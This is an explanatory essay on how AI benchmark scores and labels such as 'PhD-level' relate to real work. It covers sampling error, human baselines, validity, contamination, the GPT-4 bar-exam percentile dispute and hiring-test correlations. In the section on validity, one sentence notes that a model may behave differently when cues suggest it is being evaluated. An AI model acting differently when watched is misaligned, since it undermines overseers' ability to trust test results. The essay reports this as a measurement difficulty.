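# How AI benchmark scores and labels such as "PhD-level" relate to performance at real work

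## Benchmarks, credentials and validity

In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the top scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one scale. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested these two AI models and four others on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, the small research organisation that publishes the index. None of the six met the standard Epoch sets for its own employees.

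People often describe AI systems by the human credential their test scores seem to match, such as "graduate-level", "expert" or "PhD-level". These descriptions are capability labels, and a job title such as "research intern" can also be one. People who hear that a system is PhD-level tend to expect roughly what they would expect from a person with a PhD. Whether they are right depends on what the test measured and what a PhD certifies in a person, neither of which is obvious.

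### How a benchmark produces a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models, the systems behind chatbots, and treated each as a task and a metric that together stand for some phenomenon. In its example, GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school math word problems, and the metric is exact match, which counts an answer as correct only if it is identical to the one in the key.

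Each question is marked right or wrong, and the score is the share answered correctly, so 160 right answers out of 200 make 80%. But the 200 questions are a sample of the many that the designers could have written, and a different sample would have given a somewhat different score. If the sample is random, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200), or about 2.8 percentage points, and the plausible range for the model's score on the whole pool is about 74% to 86%. A rival model's score of 83% may therefore be higher only by chance. Only 16% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for comparing results. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published a method for estimating both "generalized accuracy", the expected score over the larger pool, and the difficulty of each question. NIST tested the method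 on 22 leading models and three common benchmarks, and in many cases it measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques do.

Bean and colleagues found that 81% of the benchmarks in their sample used exact match scoring, and 41% used nothing else. Exact match suits questions with one right answer. A research plan or a chart has no answer key, so graders need a rubric, a list of separate requirements to score the work against. The grader may be a person or another language model. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, warns that automated grading encourages designers to test abilities that a machine can easily score instead of the ones they care about. The mix of tasks in Bean and colleagues' sample is consistent with this concern,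 though it doesn't prove the cause. Fewer than a tenth of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, while 37% used representative ones such as exam-style science questions.

Designers also decide how to count repeated attempts. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving any problem in a set on a given try, and the tries are independent. Its average over attempts is 30%. The pass@k rule counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts succeeds, so with five attempts the model would score 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. Both figures are accurate, but an employee normally hands in one version, so 30% is the better guide to work unless someone can pick out the good attempt from the five.

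None of these numbers shows how the model compares with people. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported a record score of 174 on Epoch's index for Fable 5.2. That score places the model above earlier ones, but it isn't a percentage of human ability or of anything else. To compare a model with people, researchers need a human baseline, which is the score of a stated group of people on the same tasks.

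What a comparison between an AI system and people shows depends on which people take part. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, working under the same instructions and with the same tools as the AI system. That sample would suit a claim about people in general but not one about specialists, because a model could beat the average adult at organic chemistry and still be much worse than any chemist. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, asks developers to state how many people took part, what qualifications they had and how they were recruited. Developers who call the baseline "expert" must also state the participants' field of expertise.

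Benchmark reports often omit a human baseline or don't state how long people had to take the test. About a third of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review included a human baseline. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on benchmarks that combine images and text. Of these, 49 had a human baseline, but only one of those stated a time limit for the people who took the test. Scores depend on how much time people have, so a reader of the other 48 reports can't tell whether the model was compared with people who had two minutes per question or a whole afternoon.

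### Answering a question and doing a job

In a question-and-answer benchmark, the model receives text and returns text. Usually the question contains everything the model needs except background knowledge, and the model loses one mark for a mistake.

An agent is an AI model that uses tools to work through many steps towards a given goal. The software around the model, called the scaffold, gives it tools, memory and a working loop. In a typical loop, the scaffold sends the model the goal and a list of tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. The model replies with a request to use one of them. The scaffold carries out the request, adds the result to the record of the work so far and sends everything back. This repeats until the model signals that the job is finished or the budget runs out. The model can act only through the scaffold, so an agent's score measures the two together,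 and a different scaffold can change the score even when the model stays the same.

An agent also faces different demands, because it has to find out what the job requires and notice when something has gone wrong. Early mistakes can carry over into later steps. If it copies a wrong figure from a spreadsheet, the chart will be wrong, and so will the paragraph about the chart. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in the October issue of *The Epoch Brief*, describe a test of this kind in which Epoch gave each model its own workspace, about as much context as a new hire, and a single attempt.

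The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science limits its guidance to automatically graded tests of models. It excludes tests of agents and "expert capability assessment", which means judging whether a system can perform specialised tasks at a professional level. The network thinks this requires people who know the field. NIST similarly acknowledges, in the notice for its draft guide *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, that automated benchmarks cannot meet every objective of an evaluation, though they are useful to organisations short of time or expertise.

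### What a human credential certifies

A capability label borrows its meaning from a credential, and an exam is only one part of what stands behind a credential.

Medical graduates in the United States have to pass licensing exams, but they also have to treat patients under senior doctors for at least a year before a state will grant them a full licence. The state's medical board can later suspend that licence, and a patient who comes to harm can sue. A PhD depends even less on exams. American doctoral students typically take a qualifying exam in their first years, and passing it makes them candidates for the degree. They earn the degree itself through several years of supervised research, ending in a thesis that a committee must accept as a contribution to the field. Employers then ask for references from people who have watched the applicant work, and often start new employees on probation.

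A credential combines several kinds of evidence. The exam tests knowledge under set conditions, supervised practice shows what the person does with real cases, and references describe their reliability over months or years. Accountability gives the holder something to lose, but it isn't evidence about the past.

In people, expert knowledge usually comes with practical experience. Someone who can answer hard questions about laboratory chemistry, for example, has almost always spent a long time in laboratories and picked up habits there that exams don't test, such as labelling flasks and admitting that a result looks odd. Examiners can leave those habits untested because the candidate's experience more or less guarantees them. A language model can reach the same score without that experience, in which case the score is evidence only of what the questions covered. A company can gather the missing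 evidence about an AI system by trying it on real cases under supervision and recording how it does. That record would be closer to a credential than any benchmark score is, but the people who built the system or put it to work would still be accountable for it.

### Validity and other properties of a test

Psychologists faced the same problem long ago in measuring intelligence and personality, which nobody can observe directly, and AI researchers have adopted their vocabulary.

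Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. For example, if a reasoning test accepts answers only in a strict computer format, a model that reasons well but formats badly will get a low score because of its formatting. NIST counts construct validity among the open problems of AI measurement because claims about abilities such as mathematical reasoning often do not match what the benchmark measures.

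Content validity is the degree to which a benchmark's tasks cover the whole ability it is meant to measure, not just the part that is easy to test. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition for school pupils. Calculators are forbidden, so the setters choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, and a good score is not evidence of skill at harder arithmetic.

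Predictive validity is the degree to which test scores predict a later outcome, such as performance at work. A programming benchmark has it if the models that score highest go on to write the code that reviewers accept most often. Establishing this requires data on the later outcome, not just study of the questions, and such data are slow and expensive to collect. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), a critique of how researchers evaluate agents, treats content and predictive validity as evidence for or against construct validity, which makes construct validity the broadest of the three. A test that covers little of a job can still predict performance well, as a short vocabulary quiz might for editors.

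AI testers face a difficulty that examiners of people mostly don't. A model may behave differently when cues in the input suggest that it is being evaluated, as the International Network's guidance points out, and those cues are unlikely to be present in ordinary use.

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company's announcement of that model, reports 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems, so a later model can improve on that score by at most two points. The ability a saturated benchmark tests may keep growing without being measured, and abilities it doesn't test may be weak.

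Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. If that data includes a published exam and its answer key, the model may recall the answers instead of working them out, and it will then do worse on new questions of the same difficulty. Keeping the questions private lowers the risk. Looking up the answers online during the test makes a model's score just as misleading, but it isn't contamination.

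Calibration, a property of the system rather than the test, is how closely a system's confidence matches how often it is right. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 90% confidence, about nine in ten are right. Accuracy scores don't measure calibration, so two models can both score 80% and be calibrated very differently. If a model marks its doubtful answers, a colleague can focus on checking those, but a colleague has to check every answer from a model that is equally confident in all of them.

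### From a score to accepted work

There are four steps between a benchmark score and useful work: people label a model based on its score, infer its ability from the label, let it work unsupervised because they expect that ability, and accept the result. For example, people might call a model "PhD-level" because it answers 90% of a set of graduate-level science questions correctly, while a group of doctoral students answers 70% correctly.

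The label "PhD-level" is based on a comparison between a model's benchmark score and the scores of students. That comparison may be fair, but it may also rely on students who were answering outside their own subject, or on questions that were in the model's training data.

People who read the label will usually expect a wider range of abilities than the test measured. People with PhDs design experiments and judge which results to trust, but the 90% score was for answering questions. The label can also understate what a model can do. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra has already helped to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, which most people with doctorates in the subject have never done.

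A model may have the expected ability and still fail to use it reliably without supervision. One that can design a sound experiment on request may lose track of a week-long project, or go ahead with a doubtful decision that it should have referred to a person. Referring such decisions or questions to a person is called escalation. It depends on calibration, because an agent must recognize when it is likely to be wrong in order to stop and ask at the right time.

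Finished work still has to satisfy whoever asked for it, so partial success counts for less than it does on a test. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models in Epoch's October round met 65% of the rubric's requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected or revised all of their work if a human had submitted it.

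## How a test score becomes a label such as "PhD-level"

Anyone who turns a test score into a label such as "PhD-level" has to choose the questions and the people to compare the model with, average the scores on each side, compare the two averages, and then generalize the result from the questions to a profession. Each step leaves out information that a reader can't recover from the label alone.

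### Choosing the questions

Much of the evidence for academic labels comes from three benchmarks. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) introduced the oldest, MMLU. This multiple-choice test has at least 100 questions on each subject, and its subjects range from the humanities to the hard sciences. GPQA, short for "Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A", consists of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry whose answers are hard to find with a search engine. Developers usually report results on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) introduced the third benchmark, a set of 2,500 questions across dozens of subjects, because models were by then scoring over 90% on MMLU.

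Every question in these benchmarks has a known answer that a computer can mark. Much of a doctoral student's work doesn't fit that format, such as deciding which question is worth three years of research. Programming tests have a similar gap. *SLR-Eval* (2026) surveyed the 26 public coding benchmarks that six developers reported in 39 model releases between October 2025 and October 2026. In 24 of them, each task states in advance what the program should do. According to their public documentation, none of the 26 requires a model to judge whether the specified behaviour is a good idea, a question software engineers often argue about.

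The tests also cover a narrower range of subjects than the label suggests. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) reports that GPQA Diamond is 47% chemistry, 43% physics and 10% biology. A GPQA score is therefore no evidence about other subjects in which people earn PhDs, such as history and economics. Mathematics makes up 41% of Humanity's Last Exam.

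The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam, to which nearly 1,000 experts contributed, also rejected any question that a leading model answered correctly at the time, according to the University of Sydney's *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4o then scored 2.7% and its stronger o1 model 8%. Those scores partly reflect this filtering, so they don't show how the models would have done on expert questions that weren't selected for being too hard for them.

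Some answer keys also contain errors. Baack and colleagues cite a review by FutureHouse, a research organisation, which found that about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam had answers that conflicted with published research. A chemist who knows the literature may be marked wrong on those questions. The review seems to have done little to discourage developers from citing the exam, since more than 60% of its mentions in 2025 release announcements came afterwards.

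### Choosing the people

The designers of MMLU estimated its "expert-level" score of 89.8% without having a group of experts sit the test. They used 95th-percentile scores from the real exams that supplied some of the questions, such as about 87% for the US medical licensing exams. Where they had no figure, they made "an educated guess". They did test unspecialised online workers, who scored 34.5%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among the four options.

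The resulting "expert" scores near the top in every subject, which no real person does. But most people who take a licensing exam are just finishing their training and have little experience of independent practice. A model that scores 90% has therefore met a high standard for breadth of knowledge without being compared with experienced doctors.

GPQA has a measured human baseline. According to its designers' results, as quoted in the newsletter From the New World, experts in a question's subject scored 65%, or 74% after a conservative allowance for clear mistakes, and skilled non-experts scored 34%. The non-experts were PhD candidates in other fields who had web access and an incentive to do well. GPQA's designers wanted to study how people could supervise an AI system whose answers they couldn't easily check, so they needed questions that skilled non-experts would get wrong.

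A person with a PhD can still score 34% on this test, because a doctorate in physics is little help with organic chemistry. The experts' 65% is an average over people who each answered questions in their own field. A model that scores 65% across all three sciences has a range that hardly any individual PhD holder has, so "PhD-level" understates its breadth.

A baseline also applies only to the questions that people answered. From the New World gives the 65% and 34% for GPQA as a whole, while *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), a paper on software for running benchmarks, gives the same figures for the Diamond selection. Experts may find a selection easier or harder than the full set, so comparing a model's Diamond score with the 65% is rough at best.

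Even within one group, it matters whether the model has to beat the average member or the best. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on the maintenance of industrial equipment, put 40 questions to nine people and 29 models. The people averaged 45%, and the best scored 67.5%. Six models beat the human average by more than chance would explain, but none beat the best person by more than chance would explain. These results fit both "better than humans" and "no better than a good human". The study didn't require participants to have certified credentials in fault detection, so neither label should be read as a comparison with certified technicians.

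The best-known dispute about a comparison group concerns the bar exam, which law graduates in the United States must normally pass to practise. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it said the model had scored around the top 10% of test-takers. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, tried to find the source of that percentile. The body that writes the exam publishes no percentiles, and OpenAI's report didn't explain how it had calculated one. The figure fit a chart from the February 2019 exam in Illinois, but most people who sit the exam in February have already failed it in July, and repeat takers score much lower than first-timers.

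Martínez kept GPT-4's reported score, 298 out of 400, and changed only the people.

| Compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February test-takers, Illinois | about 90th percentile | about 95th | about 69th |
| July test-takers, Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time test-takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-timers who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The last row follows from the one above it. By his estimate, 31% of first-timers score below 270, the most common pass mark, and 62% score below GPT-4's 298. So of the 69% who pass, the share that GPT-4 beat is (62 − 31) / 69, or about 45%. (The paper's abstract gives 48%, but its results section gives 45%.) These are estimates, because Martínez had to assume that scores follow a normal distribution and to infer its spread from pass rates. The researchers who first gave GPT-4 the exam reject his conclusion,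 according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*

His re-run of the multiple-choice half nearly matched theirs, with 75.6% correct against 75.7%. He had more doubts about the essay score, because the graders hadn't followed the official procedure. The choice of comparison group also matters most for the essays, where GPT-4 drops from the 69th percentile among February's test-takers to the 15th among people who passed. So "top 10%" was least accurate for the essays, which are closer to lawyers' daily work than multiple-choice questions are.

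### Averaging the answers

An average score does not show how much a model's work varies between attempts or how bad its worst errors are. Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026), in *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative*, measured both on a task that statisticians with PhD-level training had already done for a competition in 2016. Each entrant wrote a single script to estimate the effect of a treatment in 7,700 datasets, working from written instructions without seeing the data. The effect was hard to estimate because the treatment was not assigned at random, so treated and untreated cases differed in other ways too. The organisers knew the right answers because they had simulated the outcomes.

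Perrett and colleagues gave the same instructions to OpenAI's ChatGPT Codex 5.2 twenty times and ran each script it wrote. Their main measure was the root mean squared error:

RMSE = √( average of ((estimate − true effect) / σ)² )

Here σ is the standard deviation of the outcome in each dataset, and the average covers all 7,700. Because the errors are squared, a few enormous ones outweigh many small ones. For scale, statisticians usually consider a treatment effect of 0.8 standard deviations to be large.

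Three of the twenty scripts crashed. Five ran but gave absurd results, with errors ranging from about 3 to more than 200 billion standard deviations. Eight did about as well as the middle of the human field, although their uncertainty ranges contained the true effect less often than most of the experts' did. The other four ran but were not competitive. No script matched the best human entries. The human entries were similar in quality, with a standard deviation of only 0.029 in their RMSEs.

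The eight good scripts all used a ready-made software package for a method called causal forests. In the other nine that ran, the model tried to write a different method from scratch and made mistakes. Its results so depended heavily on a choice it made near the start, which varied between attempts.

A pass-or-fail benchmark would have reduced these results to one number, perhaps 85% if the test was whether the script ran, or 40% if it was whether the result was competitive. Neither figure would show whether a failed estimate was slightly off or absurd. Larger errors aren't always more harmful, though. Any statistician would throw out an estimate that is wrong by billions of standard deviations, but someone might believe the one that was off by 3 standard deviations, which probably makes it more dangerous.

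The study covers one task and one model, which OpenAI has since replaced several times. The human entrants had volunteered for a contest in their own specialty and presumably checked their work, whereas each of the model's scripts was a fresh attempt. Perrett and colleagues argue that a statistician would have to write any better prompts, so the credit would go to the human. That is fair for prompts that give advice about methods, but software that let the model run its code would probably have caught the three crashes.

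Models can also be more consistent than experts. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compared answers to questions about research papers on microbes and cancer. The models' long answers overlapped with individual experts' answers as much as the experts' overlapped with each other, and the models agreed among themselves more than the experts did. This overlap doesn't show that the answers were correct, and the models' answers were longer, which gave them more chances to mention what an expert had mentioned. Still, the result suggests that the wild variation in the statistics study was partly due to the task.

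### Comparing the averages

Suppose a model answers 70% of 198 questions correctly and experts average 65%. The standard error of the model's score is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 198), or about 3.3 percentage points, so its accuracy on questions of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 63.5% to 76.5%. That range includes the experts' 65%, even before allowing for uncertainty in their average.

These results support the claim that the model was about as accurate as the experts on questions like these, but not that it was more accurate or that it can do an expert's work. A test with 20,000 questions instead of 198 would reduce the standard error to about 0.3 points, enough to confirm a lead of this size, but more multiple-choice questions still wouldn't show whether the model can run a laboratory.

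Actual scores are now far past this point. OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with a score of 96.0% on GPQA Diamond, and its 31-point lead over the experts is too large to be due to chance. Comparing models with each other is harder, because the six models in OpenAI's table score between 92.6% and 96.0%, a gap of about seven questions. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scores slightly higher than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on GPQA Diamond (95.3% to 93.7%) but much lower on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at a computer's command line (19.1% to 52.6%).

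GPQA Diamond is therefore saturated, and so is MMLU. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that several leading models have passed 90% on MMLU. It also notes that the reports on GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 leave the test out, though developers can have reasons other than saturation for doing so. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) found that its evidence didn't support the common assumption that keeping test questions private protects a benchmark from saturation.

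Humanity's Last Exam still separates the leading models. The best score was 38.3% in January 2026, and OpenAI's September table lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 65.0% and GPT-6 Astra at 57.2%. Both models used tools, so these two scores are hard to compare with scores obtained without tools. If many of its answer keys are wrong, the exam may stop being informative well before any model reaches 100%.

### From the questions to a profession

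*Humanity's Last Exam* cautions that high accuracy on its test "would not alone suggest autonomous research capabilities", though it would show expert-level performance on questions with checkable answers.

Public descriptions have been less careful. At a briefing before the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, placed three generations of the company's models on a school ladder. GPT-3, from 2020, had felt to him like talking to a high school student, and GPT-4, from 2023, like talking to a college student. GPT-5 felt like "an expert in any topic, like a PhD-level expert", according to the BBC's *OpenAI claims GPT-5 model boosts ChatGPT to 'PhD level'*. A month earlier Elon Musk had called his company's chatbot, Grok, "better than PhD level in everything". (Perrett and colleagues tested only an OpenAI model because, in their view, no other developer had explicitly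 claimed PhD-level expertise. Musk's words look explicit enough.)

Altman was describing how conversation with the models felt, and he didn't tie any of the levels to a test. Conversation is a poor way to assess PhD-level expertise in an unfamiliar field, because the listener can't tell whether a fluent answer is correct. The BBC's correspondent, who had early access, found that using GPT-5 felt much like using the older chatbot.

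A label such as "PhD-level" also implies that a model has mastered the earlier levels of education, as a person with a PhD would have. Language models don't learn in that order, so a model can answer a graduate chemistry question but fail at a task a school leaver could do.

Since the PhD is the highest academic degree, newer labels come from jobs. In October 2025, Altman promised an "automated research intern" by September 2026 and a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, according to the website AI Productivity. When GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described it as that intern, according to the newsletter Latent Space. Latent Space's own reviewers went further and called Astra and similar models "fully capable AI Engineers". In OpenAI's announcement, an executive at the legal software company Harvey compared Astra's approach to legal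 work to that of "a discerning lawyer".

A job title such as "intern" is in one way a better label than a degree, because the people who use it are usually thinking of work. Latent Space's reviewers had spent weeks giving the model real projects, and OpenAI keeps a record of how its agents do on research tasks that staff hand to them. But exams have a pass mark, and nobody has defined one for interns, whose work ranges from tidying spreadsheets to co-writing papers. OpenAI's announcement reports that Astra scored 40.9% on the company's internal data science tasks. It gives scores for two other models but none for a human intern, so readers can't tell whether 40.9% would be good for an intern. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) added that it remained to be seen how well the model would handle such advanced tasks in the real world without critical errors.

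### Which results developers publicise

The public mostly sees the scores that developers put in their announcements. Baack and colleagues collected these scores for 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025, and found 231 different benchmarks. Of these, 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 89 appeared in the announcement of only one model. Readers therefore often had few shared tests for comparing two companies' models.

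The exceptions include GPQA Diamond, the year's second most popular benchmark after AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. About three-quarters of the announcements with benchmark results included at least one result from the five most popular tests of general knowledge and reasoning, among them MMLU, GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam. These tests are the most easily turned into academic labels. GPQA began as a tool for studying human supervision and is now a standard measure of how clever a model is.

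Developers also describe the same test in different ways. Only 53.7% of the announcements that used LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, presented it as one, and others listed it under headings such as "reasoning". Developers wholly or partly created at least 36 of the benchmarks on which they reported their own scores. Baack and colleagues conclude that benchmarks in announcements work more as storytelling devices than as standard measurements. This finding is about publicity, since their data cover press releases and company blogs. The technical documents that accompany many models often contain more results, but far fewer people read them.

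### The case for labels

Labels are quick to grasp. A hospital manager who has never heard of GPQA won't know how to interpret "96.0% on GPQA Diamond", but can at least learn from "PhD-level" that the model can handle difficult scientific questions.

The labels have also correctly reflected improvement from one model to the next. Martínez's figures, which cast doubt on the "top 10%" claim, still show a huge gain: among first-time test-takers, GPT-3.5 was at the 2nd percentile and GPT-4 at the 62nd. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) gave four OpenAI models the same 615 open-ended business questions. Average scores, with partial credit, rose from 63.9% for GPT-4 Turbo to 80.7% for GPT-4.1, 84.9% for GPT-5 and 87.2% for GPT-5.4. This order is consistent with calling GPT-4 a "college student" and GPT-5 a "PhD".

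The sizes of the gains match the labels less well. Of the 21 points between GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-5, nearly 17 had already come with GPT-4.1, a model that Altman's labels did not include. Under a stricter rule that counted only complete answers, GPT-5.4, a successor to the "PhD-level" model, succeeded on 47.6% of the questions.

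## What an exam pass predicts in people and in AI models

Employers used test scores to predict job performance long before language models took exams. Personnel psychologists have checked those predictions for most of the past century, usually by comparing people's test scores with ratings of their work. Their results show how much an employer can trust a person's score, and help explain why a model's score may deserve less trust.

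### What tests predict in hiring

For two decades, the standard summary of how well hiring methods predict job performance was a 1998 paper by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter, which combined earlier studies of many methods. In 2022, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues recalculated the estimates in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* and found that most methods predict it less well than psychologists had thought.

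The hiring methods include general ability tests, which measure reasoning, and job-knowledge tests, which cover the facts and procedures of one occupation. In a work sample, the candidate does part of the job. In a structured interview, every candidate answers the same questions and the interviewers score the answers the same way.

| Selection method | Correlation with job performance, 1998 | Correlation, 2022 | Share of variation accounted for, 2022 |
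|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 18% |
| Job-knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 16% |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 11% |
| General ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 10% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | 4% |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | under 1% |

The correlation, written r, runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that the score is no help in predicting performance along a straight line. If both quantities are in standard deviations from the average, the best straight-line prediction is:

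expected job performance = r × test score

If ability test scores and job performance have a correlation of r = 0.31, someone who scores one standard deviation above average on the test is expected to perform 0.31 standard deviations above average at work. If both follow a normal distribution, that person scores higher than about 84% of people on the test, but their expected job performance is better than that of only about 62% of workers. The test accounts for about a tenth (0.31²) of the variation in job performance. An employer who always chose such a person over an average scorer would pick the better worker about 59% of the time, compared with 50% when choosing at random.

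That advantage is small in one decision but valuable over hundreds, and employers can also combine methods. In *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) estimate that six common methods together have a correlation of 0.61, or 0.56 without the ability test.

The 2022 estimates are lower mainly because earlier summaries had applied a large statistical correction to studies that did not need it. If a company hires only the top tenth of applicants on a test, its employees' scores will all be similar, and the test will seem to predict little about them. Researchers therefore adjust the correlation upwards to estimate what it would be among all applicants. But in about 80% of the studies, researchers had tested existing employees whom the company had hired by other means, so hiring had not narrowed the range of scores in this way.

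Some psychologists, including Ones and Viswesvaran, dispute this reasoning. In *A reply to commentaries on revisiting the design of selection systems*, Sackett's team answers that the standard formulas support it, because choosing people by a test narrows the range of their scores on that test more than choosing them by something else does. The 1998 estimate rested on studies now at least 50 years old. A summary of 113 studies from this century found an even weaker link between general ability and job performance, with a corrected correlation of 0.23. The researchers suspect that ability matters less to overall performance now that fewer people work in manufacturing and more work in teams.

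The correlations also vary widely around these averages from one workplace to another. For structured interviews, the middle 80% run from 0.18 to 0.66. A correlation describes the group in which researchers measured it, so an estimate from one kind of job may be wrong for another. None of these estimates comes from AI models, so the correlation of 0.40 between people's knowledge test scores and their work may not hold for models.

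### Why the inference works for people

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. A law graduate with a high exam score is therefore likely to be good at some things the exam didn't cover, such as following a complicated email chain. Ability tests are especially good at predicting how well people learn, in education and in training at work, so a high scorer who lacks some skill on the first day can probably pick it up.

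People have to study to pass a professional exam, and studying builds other skills. Medical students can't memorise an answer to every question they might face, so they usually do better to learn how the body works and reason from there. That knowledge still helps when a patient doesn't match any textbook case. Months of revision also take planning and persistence, which employers want.

Job-knowledge tests predict performance at least as well as work samples do, although a work sample is much more like the job. One reason may be that a knowledge test partly reflects everything a person did to acquire the knowledge. The two estimates are also close enough, and vary enough between studies, that chance could explain which one is higher.

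Even for people, exams mostly measure what someone can do when trying hard for a short time. Psychologists call this "maximum performance" and distinguish it from typical performance over months. In US Army research in the 1980s, soldiers did tasks such as repairing a broken radio while a trained observer ticked off each step. Most people try their best in that situation. Performance in ordinary work also depends on how much effort people make, so Sackett and colleagues would expect ability to predict it less well than it predicts performance on such tests.

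### How a model can pass without the other skills

OpenAI promoted GPT-4 with its results on professional exams. In *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, a 2023 article in their newsletter AI Snake Oil, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that such results, even if accurate, reveal very little about how a model would handle the problems professionals face.

Narayanan and Kapoor's first concern was contamination. GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021. Another researcher, Horace He, had found that the model solved ten of ten easy problems from before 2021 on Codeforces, a programming competition website, but none of ten recent ones. Narayanan and Kapoor then tried problems from different weeks of 2021. GPT-4 regularly solved easy ones from before 5 September and none from after 12 September. When they gave it only the title of a problem, it produced a link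 to the contest where the problem had appeared, though it had no internet access.

This is good evidence that GPT-4 had memorised programming problems, but it doesn't show that the professional exam scores were inflated. OpenAI's Codeforces result came from recent problems, on which the model did badly, and the bar exam it used was apparently new. Outsiders couldn't check the other exams for contamination. OpenAI had checked by searching the training data for matching strings of 50 characters, which would miss a question if someone had changed its names and numbers.

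No More Marking's *What is the right way of assessing AI?* points out that examiners disqualify a candidate who saw the exam paper the night before, whatever the score, because what matters is the conclusions people can draw from the score.

A model can also benefit from recall without having seen the exact question. Exam questions resemble each other far more than they resemble a lawyer's or doctor's daily tasks, and a model has read a huge number of them. It may be able to answer a new question by adapting answers to similar ones, with much less reasoning than a student would need. Professional exams also weight subject knowledge heavily, because practical skills are hard to test on a computer. Narayanan and Kapoor object that subject knowledge is what language models are best at.

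Training towards a test can further weaken the inference from score to ability. Students do this too, but their time is limited. A developer can train several versions of a model on thousands of practice questions in the same format and keep the one that scores highest. The score can then rise faster than the underlying ability, even without contamination (real test questions in the training data). Developers can also choose which results to publish. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) cites evidence that such selective reporting distorted Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots.

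Models' abilities are also less consistent than people's. A child who can work out how many apples Anna has left can also do it when the problem is about Boris. Kearns points to several studies in which rewording a question, or changing the names in an arithmetic problem, changed models' scores drastically. An examiner can test a person on a few examples of a skill and assume they can do the others, but may need to test a model on many more.

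Narayanan and Kapoor suspected that GPT-4's reasoning was shallow. That part of their argument is out of date, because OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra has helped to solve open problems in mathematics, and it could not have memorized their solutions. Their objection to the exams still stands, because a high mark alone can't show whether a model reasoned or remembered the answers. They wanted researchers to test models on professionals' real tasks and to study professionals who use AI at work.

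### What benchmark scores predict

Only data can show whether a particular benchmark predicts anything else, and benchmark designers often don't collect any. In the review of 445 benchmarks by Bean and colleagues, 53.4% of the papers gave some evidence that the test measured what it was supposed to, though that evidence could be as little as an argument that the tasks were realistic. Only 31.2% compared the results with a more realistic setting. Of the papers that defined the ability they tested, nearly half chose one whose definition is contested. These percentages are approximate because two reviewers reading the same paper agreed only moderately, and the review includes no papers published after 2024.

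In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) tested whether models' scores on common-sense benchmarks predict their performance on other tasks that also seem to need common sense. They gave 23 openly available models four well-known multiple-choice benchmarks, on subjects such as everyday physics and social situations, and then eight other tasks. In one, False Beliefs, the model has to keep track of what a character wrongly believes. In another, TRIP, it has to judge whether the events in a story are physically plausible. Others involve sarcasm, hints and indirect requests.

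High benchmark scores correlated with good results mainly on the False Beliefs and TRIP tasks. On the task about implied meaning, some correlations were negative. Typically, at most about one of the top three models on a benchmark was also in the top three on a task, so a buyer who chose a model by its benchmark score would often have missed the best one for the task.

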